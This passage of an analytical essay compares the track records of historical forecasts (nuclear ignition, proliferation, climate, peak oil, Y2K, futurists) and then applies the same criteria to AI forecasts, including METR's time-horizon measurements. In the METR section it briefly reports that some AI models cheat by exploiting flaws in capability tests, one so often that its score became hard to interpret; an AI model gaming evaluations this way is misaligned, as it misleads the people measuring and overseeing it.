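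Compton's figure did not come from a calculation either, so the name fits better than Tegmark can have intended. (The Ukrainian site dev.ua, retelling the Guardian report, gives the figure as 1 in 3 million, a ninth of what Compton said.) LA-602 was convincing because physicists agreed on what would make the fire spread, had measured most of the quantities involved, and could set an upper limit on the rest. A skeptic could check it line by line, as Weaver and Wood effectively did. Researchers have no agreed equation for how an AI might escape control and no accepted upper limits to put in one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the skeptical group's, and nobody could point to an arithmetical mistake by either group.

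Companies asked to calculate their own risk may also be too lenient about how much risk is acceptable. Kent found this problem in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had estimated upper bounds on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, and their first draft said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such comments after he objected. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk beforehand and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. An AI company that followed his advice would have to set its limit before it estimated the risk from its own system.

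None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. There is no calculation like LA-602 for AI, so nobody can rule out the danger as Bethe ruled out ignition, and the 90% figure is still an opinion, even though a model accompanies it.

### Twenty-five nuclear powers

When Kennedy (1963) answered a question about test ban talks in *The President's News Conference*, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could see a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

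| Year | Kennedy's fear | Countries with the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 5 or 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6 or 7 |
| 2026 | none given | 9 |

The uncertainty is about Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The count for 1975 also includes India, which had exploded one device and called it peaceful.

Kennedy's forecast was a conditional projection. He said all this might happen "unless we are successful", by which he meant successful in securing a test ban. Quotations of the forecast tend to omit this condition. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces those words with an ellipsis. The condition was partly met five months later, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground.

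But the test ban probably did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign it, India tested underground, and Israel acquired its weapons without any acknowledged test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more likely to have limited the spread. Under it, countries without the bomb promised not to get one and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. The inspectors missed a good deal, including part of a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before 1991 at a site they were visiting. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

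Alliances and direct pressure also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These cases support the proponents' view that the danger was real and that deliberate effort contained it.

But Canada could have built a bomb in the 1950s and never seriously tried, and Sweden gave up its programme largely because it decided that a bomb would make it less safe. Counting the countries able to build a weapon would have given a number close to Kennedy's, but many of them didn't want one and needed no warning to stop them. Each explanation is true of some countries, so it is impossible to say how far the count would have risen without the treaties. It would very likely be higher than nine,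 but there is no good reason to think it would have reached 25 by the 1970s.

### Snow's certainty

The novelist C. P. Snow forecast disaster with far more confidence than Kennedy. Snow had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he said that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and he called this a statistical truth.

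He told his audience that the powers would run some risk if they began to restrict nuclear weapons, starting with a test ban. Otherwise, he said, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. Speaking "as responsibly as I can," he predicted that China and "several other states" would have a stock of bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most.

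Snow was right about China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, and wrong about several other states. The test ban of 1963 came within his ten years, but it only weakly supports the defence that the world took the safer option, because the arms race he feared continued. The American and Soviet stockpiles together grew from about 20,000 weapons in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970. Some bombs did go off by accident, but without a nuclear explosion. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in their hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium.

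Snow had a sound argument that bombs would go off eventually, but he gave no argument that it would happen within ten years. Any constant yearly chance of disaster, however small, adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% after ten years and 95% after three hundred.

### How near the near misses were

Deterrence is the usual explanation for the long peace between nuclear powers. If each side can retaliate after being attacked, neither gains by striking first. Deterrence does not explain why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons on enemies that had none, and some scholars credit a moral taboo for this restraint. People who think the world was mostly lucky usually cite accidents, which neither deterrence nor a taboo prevents.

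On 24 January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One descended by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to arm it. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia laboratory, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Critics reply that the switch, which the crew had to set deliberately, was the safeguard against a crash and it worked, whereas several of the other steps were supposed to happen whenever a bomb fell from an aircraft. Jones's worry is still reasonable, because a short circuit might have set the switch as the aircraft broke up.

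The other case is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Popular accounts say he saved the world. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts the alarm would have led to a launch, since commanders would have looked for confirmation from radar, which would have shown no missiles. But Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that year, and they would have had only minutes to decide.

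Both disputes are about what would have happened if one thing had gone differently, so no document is likely to settle them. But the peaceful outcome limits how close such incidents came to a nuclear explosion on average. If historians agreed on twenty comparable near misses, each with a 50% chance of an explosion, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been about one in a million. At 14% each, it would have been about one in twenty. A few of the incidents could still have come very close.

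### Eighty-one years without an attack

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Suppose that the chance of an attack, p, has been the same in every one of the 81 years since, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of a record with no attacks is then

(1 − p)^81

This equals 5% when p is about 3.6%. A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on an event's chance per trial at roughly 3/n after n trials without the event. Here 3/81 gives 3.7%.

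| Chance of an attack each year | Probability of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 26% | 3 in 100 billion |
| 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The top row shows Snow's rate, if his certainty meant a 95% chance within ten years. The record almost rules out that rate. Even the second row's rate, equivalent to a 50% chance of an attack in each decade, is now very hard to believe.

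The record is much less helpful for choosing between the rates that people still argue about. It is only 2.1 times as likely if the annual chance of an attack is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so someone who began by giving the two rates equal odds should now give the lower rate 68%. It would take about 330 years without an attack to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. The chance of an attack in the next hundred years is 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower, a large difference for anyone planning ahead.

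The yearly risk of nuclear war has certainly not been constant. It must have been far higher in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1995. If one year carried a 30% chance and the other eighty carried 0.5% each, the probability of no nuclear war over the whole period would be 47%, almost the same as for a steady 1% a year. The absence of war therefore limits estimates of the total risk but doesn't show how that risk was distributed over time. The present risk is also uncertain, because a low average may include a few very dangerous weeks, and such weeks could come again.

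In his paper on the collider, Kent warns against a related mistake, treating an upper bound as an estimate. One group of physicists had bounded the risk at 1 in 50 million over ten years and concluded that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if every ten-year run carried that maximum risk, 50 million of them would more likely than not destroy the Earth. Similarly, the 3.7% annual risk of nuclear attack given by the rule of three is an upper bound, and the true figure could be a thousandth of that.

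### Records that only survivors can read

Billions of people would be left to record an attack on one city, but nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone. This is an example of *observation selection*, which means that what people can observe depends on their being there to observe it. Anyone who looks back will find no human extinction, whether the risk was 1% a year or a thousandth of that. On this view, the likelihood ratio between those two levels of risk is 1, and past survival is no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

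The effect is smaller when a war leaves survivors. One way to measure it is to weight each possible history by the number of people left to look back on it. The table shows how strongly 81 years without nuclear war would then favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1%.

| Share of people who survive a war | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
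| Nobody | 1 |

James Lewis of CSIS says that a full-scale nuclear war a few decades ago would have killed hundreds of millions of people, which would have left roughly nine in ten alive. In that case, the arithmetic in the previous section hardly changes. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia would block the sun and ruin harvests, and that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people. If they are right, the peaceful record is weaker evidence about wars of that size, but no weaker about smaller ones.

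Philosophers disagree about whether to weight histories in this way. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty expert marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen had meant to miss. By the same reasoning, human survival would be some evidence that the risk is low. The dispute matters a good deal for forecasts of extinction, including extinction from AI, but very little for Snow's forecast, because many people would have survived the bombs he predicted.

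### What each side takes from the nuclear record

Skeptics group Snow and Kennedy with Ehrlich, as eminent men who predicted a disaster that did not happen. Snow deserves the comparison, because he called the disaster a certainty, gave a date, and was wrong about the war and most of the spread. Kennedy, however, spoke only of a possibility. Both men were arguing for a treaty when they made their forecasts, which gave them a reason to choose alarming numbers.

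The nuclear case is harder for Lewis to use, because he exempts nuclear war from his list of false alarms. His essay for CSIS also says that dismantling the arsenals has reduced the danger. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Governments gave up most of them under agreements they negotiated for fear of war. So in the case of the one danger Lewis accepts as real, people were right to take alarming forecasts seriously.

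Proponents go further and credit the warnings with preventing the disaster. As with the epidemic projections, the timing only partly supports this. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments far more than any speech. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their account better, because diplomats began to work towards it in the late 1950s, when only three countries had tested a bomb.

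The belief that war was certain could also have caused one. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the Nagasaki bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and favoured attacking first, while the Soviets had few bombs or none. His advice might have saved lives if war had been inevitable, but he was wrong about that. The war has not happened in 81 years, and a president who followed his advice would have started it.

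## Which features separated the forecasts that held from those that failed

C. P. Snow's forecast of nuclear explosions failed even though he was certain of it, while Leo Szilard correctly forecast a nuclear chain reaction despite being unsure. Either result is easy to explain afterwards, but it is harder to find a feature that the successful forecasts share and the failed ones lack, because that requires asking the same questions about every case.

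### Nine forecasts compared

Five questions apply to the forecasts in every episode. Had anyone measured the growth rate or other quantity the forecast depended on? How far ahead did the forecast reach, in years or doublings? How many uncertain steps lay between the mechanism and the claimed outcome? Did the forecaster model the limits and human responses that might interfere? Did the forecast include a condition and a date?

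| Forecast | Measured? | Reach | Uncertain links | Limits and responses modelled? | Condition or date? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 spread, 23 February 2020 | Partly | 6 doublings, 4 weeks | 1 | No | Date | Held |
| Ebola in Liberia, 2014 | Partly | 7 doublings, 4 months | 1 | Only in other scenarios | Both | 28 times too high |
| World population, 1968 | Yes | 1 doubling, 35 years | 1 | No | Both, loosely | Held, 9% too high |
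| Mass famine, 1968 | Partly | 10 to 20 years | 5 | Mentioned and dismissed | Date | Failed |
| Fusion power, 1971 | Partly | 10 to 20 years | About 21 | No | Both | Failed |
| Chain reaction, 1933 | No | No date; took 9 years | 1 | Yes | Condition | Held |
| Bombs cannot ignite the air, 1946 | Partly, with upper limits for the rest | A single event | 1 | Yes | Neither | Held |
| 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Partly | 2 doublings, 12 years | 2 per country | Only as a condition | Both | Failed: 6 or 7 |
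| Nuclear explosions by 1970 | No | 10 years | 3 | Only as a condition | Both | Failed |

A link counts as uncertain if the forecast needed it and a well-informed person at the time could have doubted it. The uncertain link in the COVID-19 forecast was that containment would fail, in the Ebola forecast that nobody would change their behaviour, and in Szilard's forecast that some element would release enough neutrons. For fusion, the table uses Richard Post's timetable and the 21 requirements that government planners listed five years after he wrote.

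Some of the rows make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The COVID-19 forecast, for example, is a calculation that anyone could have made from the published counts. The superforecasters did record a number three days earlier, but it was wrong.

### Weak links and slow responses

The number of links best separates the forecasts that held from those that failed. All four that held depended on a single uncertain link, and every forecast with more than one link failed. We would expect this because the probabilities of the links multiply, as they did for Ehrlich's five steps. Even if each of fusion's 21 requirements had a 95% chance of being met on time, the chance of meeting all of them would have been only 34%.

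The Ebola forecast is the exception, because it had only one link and still missed badly. That link, the assumption that people would not change their behavior, was very weak, since people who see their relatives dying nearly always change something. Rutherford's harsher dismissal of atomic power had the same defect. It rested on the single assumption that nobody would ever find a better method, which was weak because it had to hold indefinitely. Counting links is therefore misleading unless we also ask how likely each one is to hold.

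If the number of links had nothing to do with success, a split at least this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time (5 ÷ 126). With five features to try, the chance that at least one would split the forecasts this well is about 18%. The split is therefore weak evidence, and it is weaker still because anyone counting the links today knows how each forecast turned out. An admirer of Ehrlich could merge poor harvests and inadequate imports into one link, and a critic of Szilard could add pure graphite and tonnes of uranium to his.

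The number of doublings a forecast covered does not by itself separate those that held from those that failed, since the COVID-19 calculation covered six and held, while the Ebola projection covered seven and failed. But a small error in the growth rate matters more with each doubling. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than assumed, a forecast n doublings ahead will be too high by a factor of 2^(n/6), which is 12% for one doubling, a factor of two for six, and a factor of four for twelve. Ehrlich's population figure held despite a slowdown in growth mainly because it reached only one doubling ahead. A small error in the rate cannot explain the failed Ebola projection for Liberia, where cases were projected to double about seven times but doubled between two and three times.

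A forecast was more likely to hold if it came due before the process it described could change course. Most governments had barely begun to act against COVID-19 after four weeks, whereas four months was long enough for Liberians to change how they nursed Ebola patients and buried the dead. A young population changes course even more slowly, so a forecast of its growth could hold for thirty-five years.

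Measurement helped less than one might expect. Szilard was right about the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had counted the neutrons from fission, which first happened in 1939. Fusion researchers measured their plasmas very well but missed their dates, because they had promised a power station and their measurements described only the plasma. Good data are most useful when they describe the thing being forecast, as counts of people did for population.

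Only the two physics forecasts fully modelled the limits. None of the forecasts in the table modelled human behaviour well. Forecasts of COVID-19 and population held even though they left out human responses, because those responses took effect slowly. The modellers in Seattle who tried to predict the response to COVID-19 erred in both directions.

Forecasts that stated both a condition and a date were, if anything, more likely to fail. Four of the five failures had both, compared with one of the four successes. People who attach a condition to a warning are often trying to get somebody to change that condition, as Kennedy was. Conditions and dates are worth asking for because they make a forecast possible to check, but they don't make it more likely to come true.

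These famous forecasts don't show how often forecasts succeed, because people remember the ones that were frightening or spectacularly right or wrong. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, lists some that hardly anyone remembers. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 at 380 parts per million, when the true figure was about 370.

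### Exponentials, dismissive experts, doom and self-interest

People who argue that AI is a serious risk often cite exponential growth. Growth was exponential in three of the four successful forecasts (COVID-19, population and the chain reaction). But Ebola cases were also growing exponentially, Ehrlich's famine forecast rested on exponential population growth, and the best fusion plasmas improved exponentially for 26 years. If we count all three, exponential growth appears in 75% of the successes and 60% of the failures. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which would raise the probability that a forecast holds from 50% to 56%.

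Proponents also recall that experts dismissed Szilard, but experts correctly dismissed atmospheric ignition and cold fusion. Suppose that experts dismiss 60% of the bold ideas that will work and 90% of those that won't. Then dismissal is evidence *against* an idea, with a likelihood ratio of 0.67, even though experts reject most of the good ones. These percentages are invented, but dismissal would count in an idea's favour only if experts dismissed good ideas more often than bad ones.

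Some of the forecasts that held were as grim as those that failed. Ehrlich and Snow predicted disasters that didn't happen, but the warnings about COVID-19 in February 2020 proved right, as did Szilard's expectation that the world was heading for grief. The Ford Foundation warned of a crisis in India, and it came when predicted. Skeptics like to point out that a forecast ends in doom. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, since fear can make people careless, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

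Self-interest is often blamed for failed forecasts, but it was also present in some that held. Fusion companies announce early dates while raising money, and Kennedy and Snow wanted a treaty when they made their nuclear forecasts. But Szilard had patented the chain reaction he was predicting, and the physicists who said the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were building it. Their interest mattered less because other physicists could check the calculation. Outsiders can't check a company's private schedule, so a fusion company's stake in its date is a stronger reason for doubt.

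### Climate, oil and the year 2000

The nine cases suggest that a forecast does well when it relies on a few well-supported steps and its date arrives before the underlying process can change. This explanation should be tested on cases that were not used to form it, and climate projections, M. King Hubbert's forecasts of peak oil and the year 2000 computer problem meet that condition. The test is not blind, because the outcomes are well known.

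Climate projections have the best record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with observed temperatures through 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. Their average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, so a typical projection missed by roughly three-tenths of the warming that occurred.

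A temperature projection has two main links. One is how much *forcing* people will cause, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. The other is how strongly the climate will respond. To isolate the response, Hausfather and colleagues calculated

warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from twice as much carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The physics held up better than the guesses about what people would emit.

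The middle scenario of the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 overestimated warming by 54%. Part of the error arose because the scenario had forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming, rising 27% too fast, mostly because of methane and the gases used in refrigerators. Allowing for that leaves an error of about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27). Gavin Schmidt, one of four people who wrote the paper comparing the projection with observations, works at the institute where Hansen built the model, so he has a stake in the result. But the data and code are public, so critics can rerun the comparison.

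In the 1970s scientists thought that the world had been cooling for several decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling. Understanding the mechanism of warming was more useful than extrapolating from past temperatures. The climate forecasts, some of which ran for 40 years, are the strongest case here for long-range forecasting. The oceans warm slowly and countries replace power stations slowly, so there was little chance of the warming changing course.

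Some of the accurate forecasts were lucky, however. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for the response to forcing. Several early models assumed that the air warms at once, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which made them too sensitive to forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so they don't show in Mitchell's temperature score. The scores also cover only temperature, and forecasts of flooded cities or failed harvests depend on a longer chain of causes.

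In 1956 Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used the same method to forecast US and world oil production, and only the US forecast held. He assumed that production would follow a bell-shaped curve whose total area was the amount of recoverable oil. US output would peak around 1965 if the country had 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it had 200 billion. It peaked in 1970. For the world he assumed 1,250 billion barrels, which put the peak around 2000, at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. World output in 2000 was about twice that and still growing.

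Hubbert's American forecast reached 14 years ahead, in a country where drillers had already explored most of the obvious places. His world forecast reached 44 years ahead and depended on oil that nobody had looked for. These differences fit the explanation. But from 2008, companies reversed the American decline by fracturing shale to release its oil, and output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Hubbert's curve did not account for the effects of high prices and better drilling. That flaw took half a century to show, so someone who scored the American forecast in 1990 would have called it a success.

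The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. The forecast that unrepaired programs would mishandle the date relied on a single strong inference and had the most exact deadline of any forecast here. It was correct, and programmers could confirm it beforehand by setting a computer's clock forward. They still missed some faulty programs. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

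The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance that the Y2K bug would cause a severe world recession at 70%. For that to happen, many programs had to stay broken, the breakdowns had to spread from firm to firm, and managers had to find no way around them. Instead, the world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and defenders of the spending say it prevented a disaster. But Italy and Russia, which had done far less, also had few serious failures. They depended less on computers and could use repairs made elsewhere, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the steps in Yardeni's forecast were doubtful even before anyone responded.

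In all three cases, forecasts were generally more reliable about physical processes than about what people would do. The cases also show that the verdict on a forecast can change decades later, and that a forecast can be right by accident.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

A larger sample would be better than a dozen well-known stories, but Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988. Others concerned quantities that nobody had recorded. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were or had much reason to be accurate, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as extending the trend, to compare their forecasts with. He adds that hardly any studies could show which factors made forecasts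 accurate, so no collection he found provides firmer evidence than the nine-row table.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation based on their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Arb's researchers searched 475 files, which covered about a third of the three men's non-fiction and none of their fiction. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers used the author's usual time horizon. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

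| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Asimov's record impressed Karnofsky, Clarke's less so, and Heinlein's not at all. Heinlein got only one of his 17 scoreable difficult predictions right. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

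The same data allow a rough test of the idea about links. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture, which need both the technology to arrive and people to use it in a certain way. Across the three writers, 110 of 216 predictions about technology alone were right (51%), compared with 61 of the other 173 (35%). Each writer did better on technology alone. Clarke made most of the predictions, and predictions about culture may be harder to score fairly. But this sample is better evidence than the table of nine because nobody designed it to test the idea.

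Karnofsky calls the overall record "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He argues that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take seriously his view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. This is reasonable if the case rests on one prediction. But a scenario that needs three independent predictions to hold, each with Asimov's 44% hit rate, has only about a 9% chance (0.44³), though that can still be worth acting on.

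He admits that nobody knows what hit rate would count as good. Some of the hits are also doubtful. For example, Arb scored Asimov as right for a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy, but questions like these could hardly have been wrong.

Professional futurists look worse under stricter grading. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who extends exponential trends in computing to almost everything else. Of the 59 checkable predictions on the list his admirers cite, about four (7%) came true as written, though they credit him with 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored about 3% for the first half of *Visions* (1997). These percentages are not comparable with Arb's, because strict grading counts near misses as misses and excludes predictions that something "may" happen.

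In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would soon add more than a year. The real gain in the United States was about 0.2 years, so he was extrapolating from a wrong rate. In *Futurewise* (1998), Patrick Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. But cheaper lines did not lead to many lines per home, because people bought mobile phones instead.

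People who know one industry well seem to do better. The software engineer Steve Yegge made nine checkable predictions about computing in 2004, and about half came true as written. But critics are likely to choose to evaluate forecasters whose foresight they already admire, and Yegge was predicting mostly five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by waiting for someone to make a rash claim and betting against it. This method works very well for avoiding false alarms, but it would never have identified the nuclear chain reaction as a real possibility in 1933.

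Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate further into the future. Karnofsky reports that volunteers who rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true as false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Different people rated each set, which may explain some of the difference.

Forecasters have done worse at judging how confident to be than at making accurate forecasts. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the best-known works of professional futurism. A later assessment found about 45% of its forecasts accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) examined that record. By Karnofsky's account, Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he took them to be 90% to 95% sure. Karnofsky replies that people who are right 45%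 of the time about interesting questions still know something. Both points are right, and a reader can use such forecasts by halving the forecaster's confidence.

### Experts over twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting experts' forecasts before the outcomes were known. His questions offered a complete set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew how well random guessing would do. People often cite his 2005 book for the claim that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance after about five years. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than this claim had led him to expect. Few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and "long-term" in the book mostly meant three to five years. Tetlock's later tournaments, which identified the superforecasters, mostly asked about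 events one to six months away, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone forecasts decades ahead.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because change is rare and slow, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, commends it for assessing forecasts systematically instead of "cherry picking" a good or bad one.

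*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores for forecasts of which countries would acquire the bomb. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired it than to one that did not, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For the 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as the forecast period lengthened. For forecasts about borders, even the easiest task, predicting five years ahead, had a score of only 0.86.

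So experts could forecast a slow-moving process 25 years ahead, which agrees with the climate record. But the questions were fairly easy, as the paper acknowledges, because most countries never try to build a bomb. The score also measures only how well forecasters ranked countries by their likelihood of arming, so it misses errors about the total number of nuclear powers, such as Kennedy's fear of 15 or 20 by 1975. A forecaster who gave 90% to every country that later armed itself and 80% to every country that didn't would score a perfect 1 while expecting well over a hundred nuclear powers.

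## How AI forecasts compare on the same features

The forecasts that proved correct depended on a single well-supported step and covered a period too short for the process to change course. Warnings about AI usually combine three claims that meet this standard to very different degrees: that measurable AI abilities will keep growing, that AI will match human ability by a certain date, and that such AI will cause a catastrophe.

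| Claim | Measured? | Reach | Uncertain links | Limits and responses modelled? | Condition or date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured abilities grow for another year | Yes, on tasks a computer can mark | 2 to 3 doublings | 1 | No | Date |
| Human-level AI by a stated year | Partly | 1 year to 90 years | At least 3 | In some models | Date |
| AI causes a catastrophe | No | Decades, often undated | About 6 | Argued over, not measured | Sometimes |

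The claim about growth resembles the COVID-19 forecast of late February 2020, which used a partly measured growth rate and covered a short period. The claim about catastrophe depends on more uncertain steps than Ehrlich's famine forecast did.

### The length of task that AI can do

METR's measure of task length, the *time horizon*, is the best-known measure of growing AI ability. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

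chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. This S-curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it isn't evidence about whether progress will level off.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the horizon is about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, which fits b = 1. On that curve, its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and ten minutes at 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability is the main problem with this kind of AI. He is right that 50% is a low bar, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so a stricter standard gives shorter horizons without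 showing that they grow more slowly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several other misreadings. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The people METR times are new to the task, like a newly hired contractor, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

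*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, recent models' time horizons doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. If the true doubling time were 20% longer than that, a one-year forecast would be about 50% too high and a five-year forecast would be about seven times the true value.

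METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and it calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Some models also cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this so often that its score depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

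*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

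### Tests and real work

AI companies have begun to report how well their models do on the companies' own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of tasks that AI agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

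In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these data to argue against the forecasts built on METR's curve. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. If real work followed the same trend with a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

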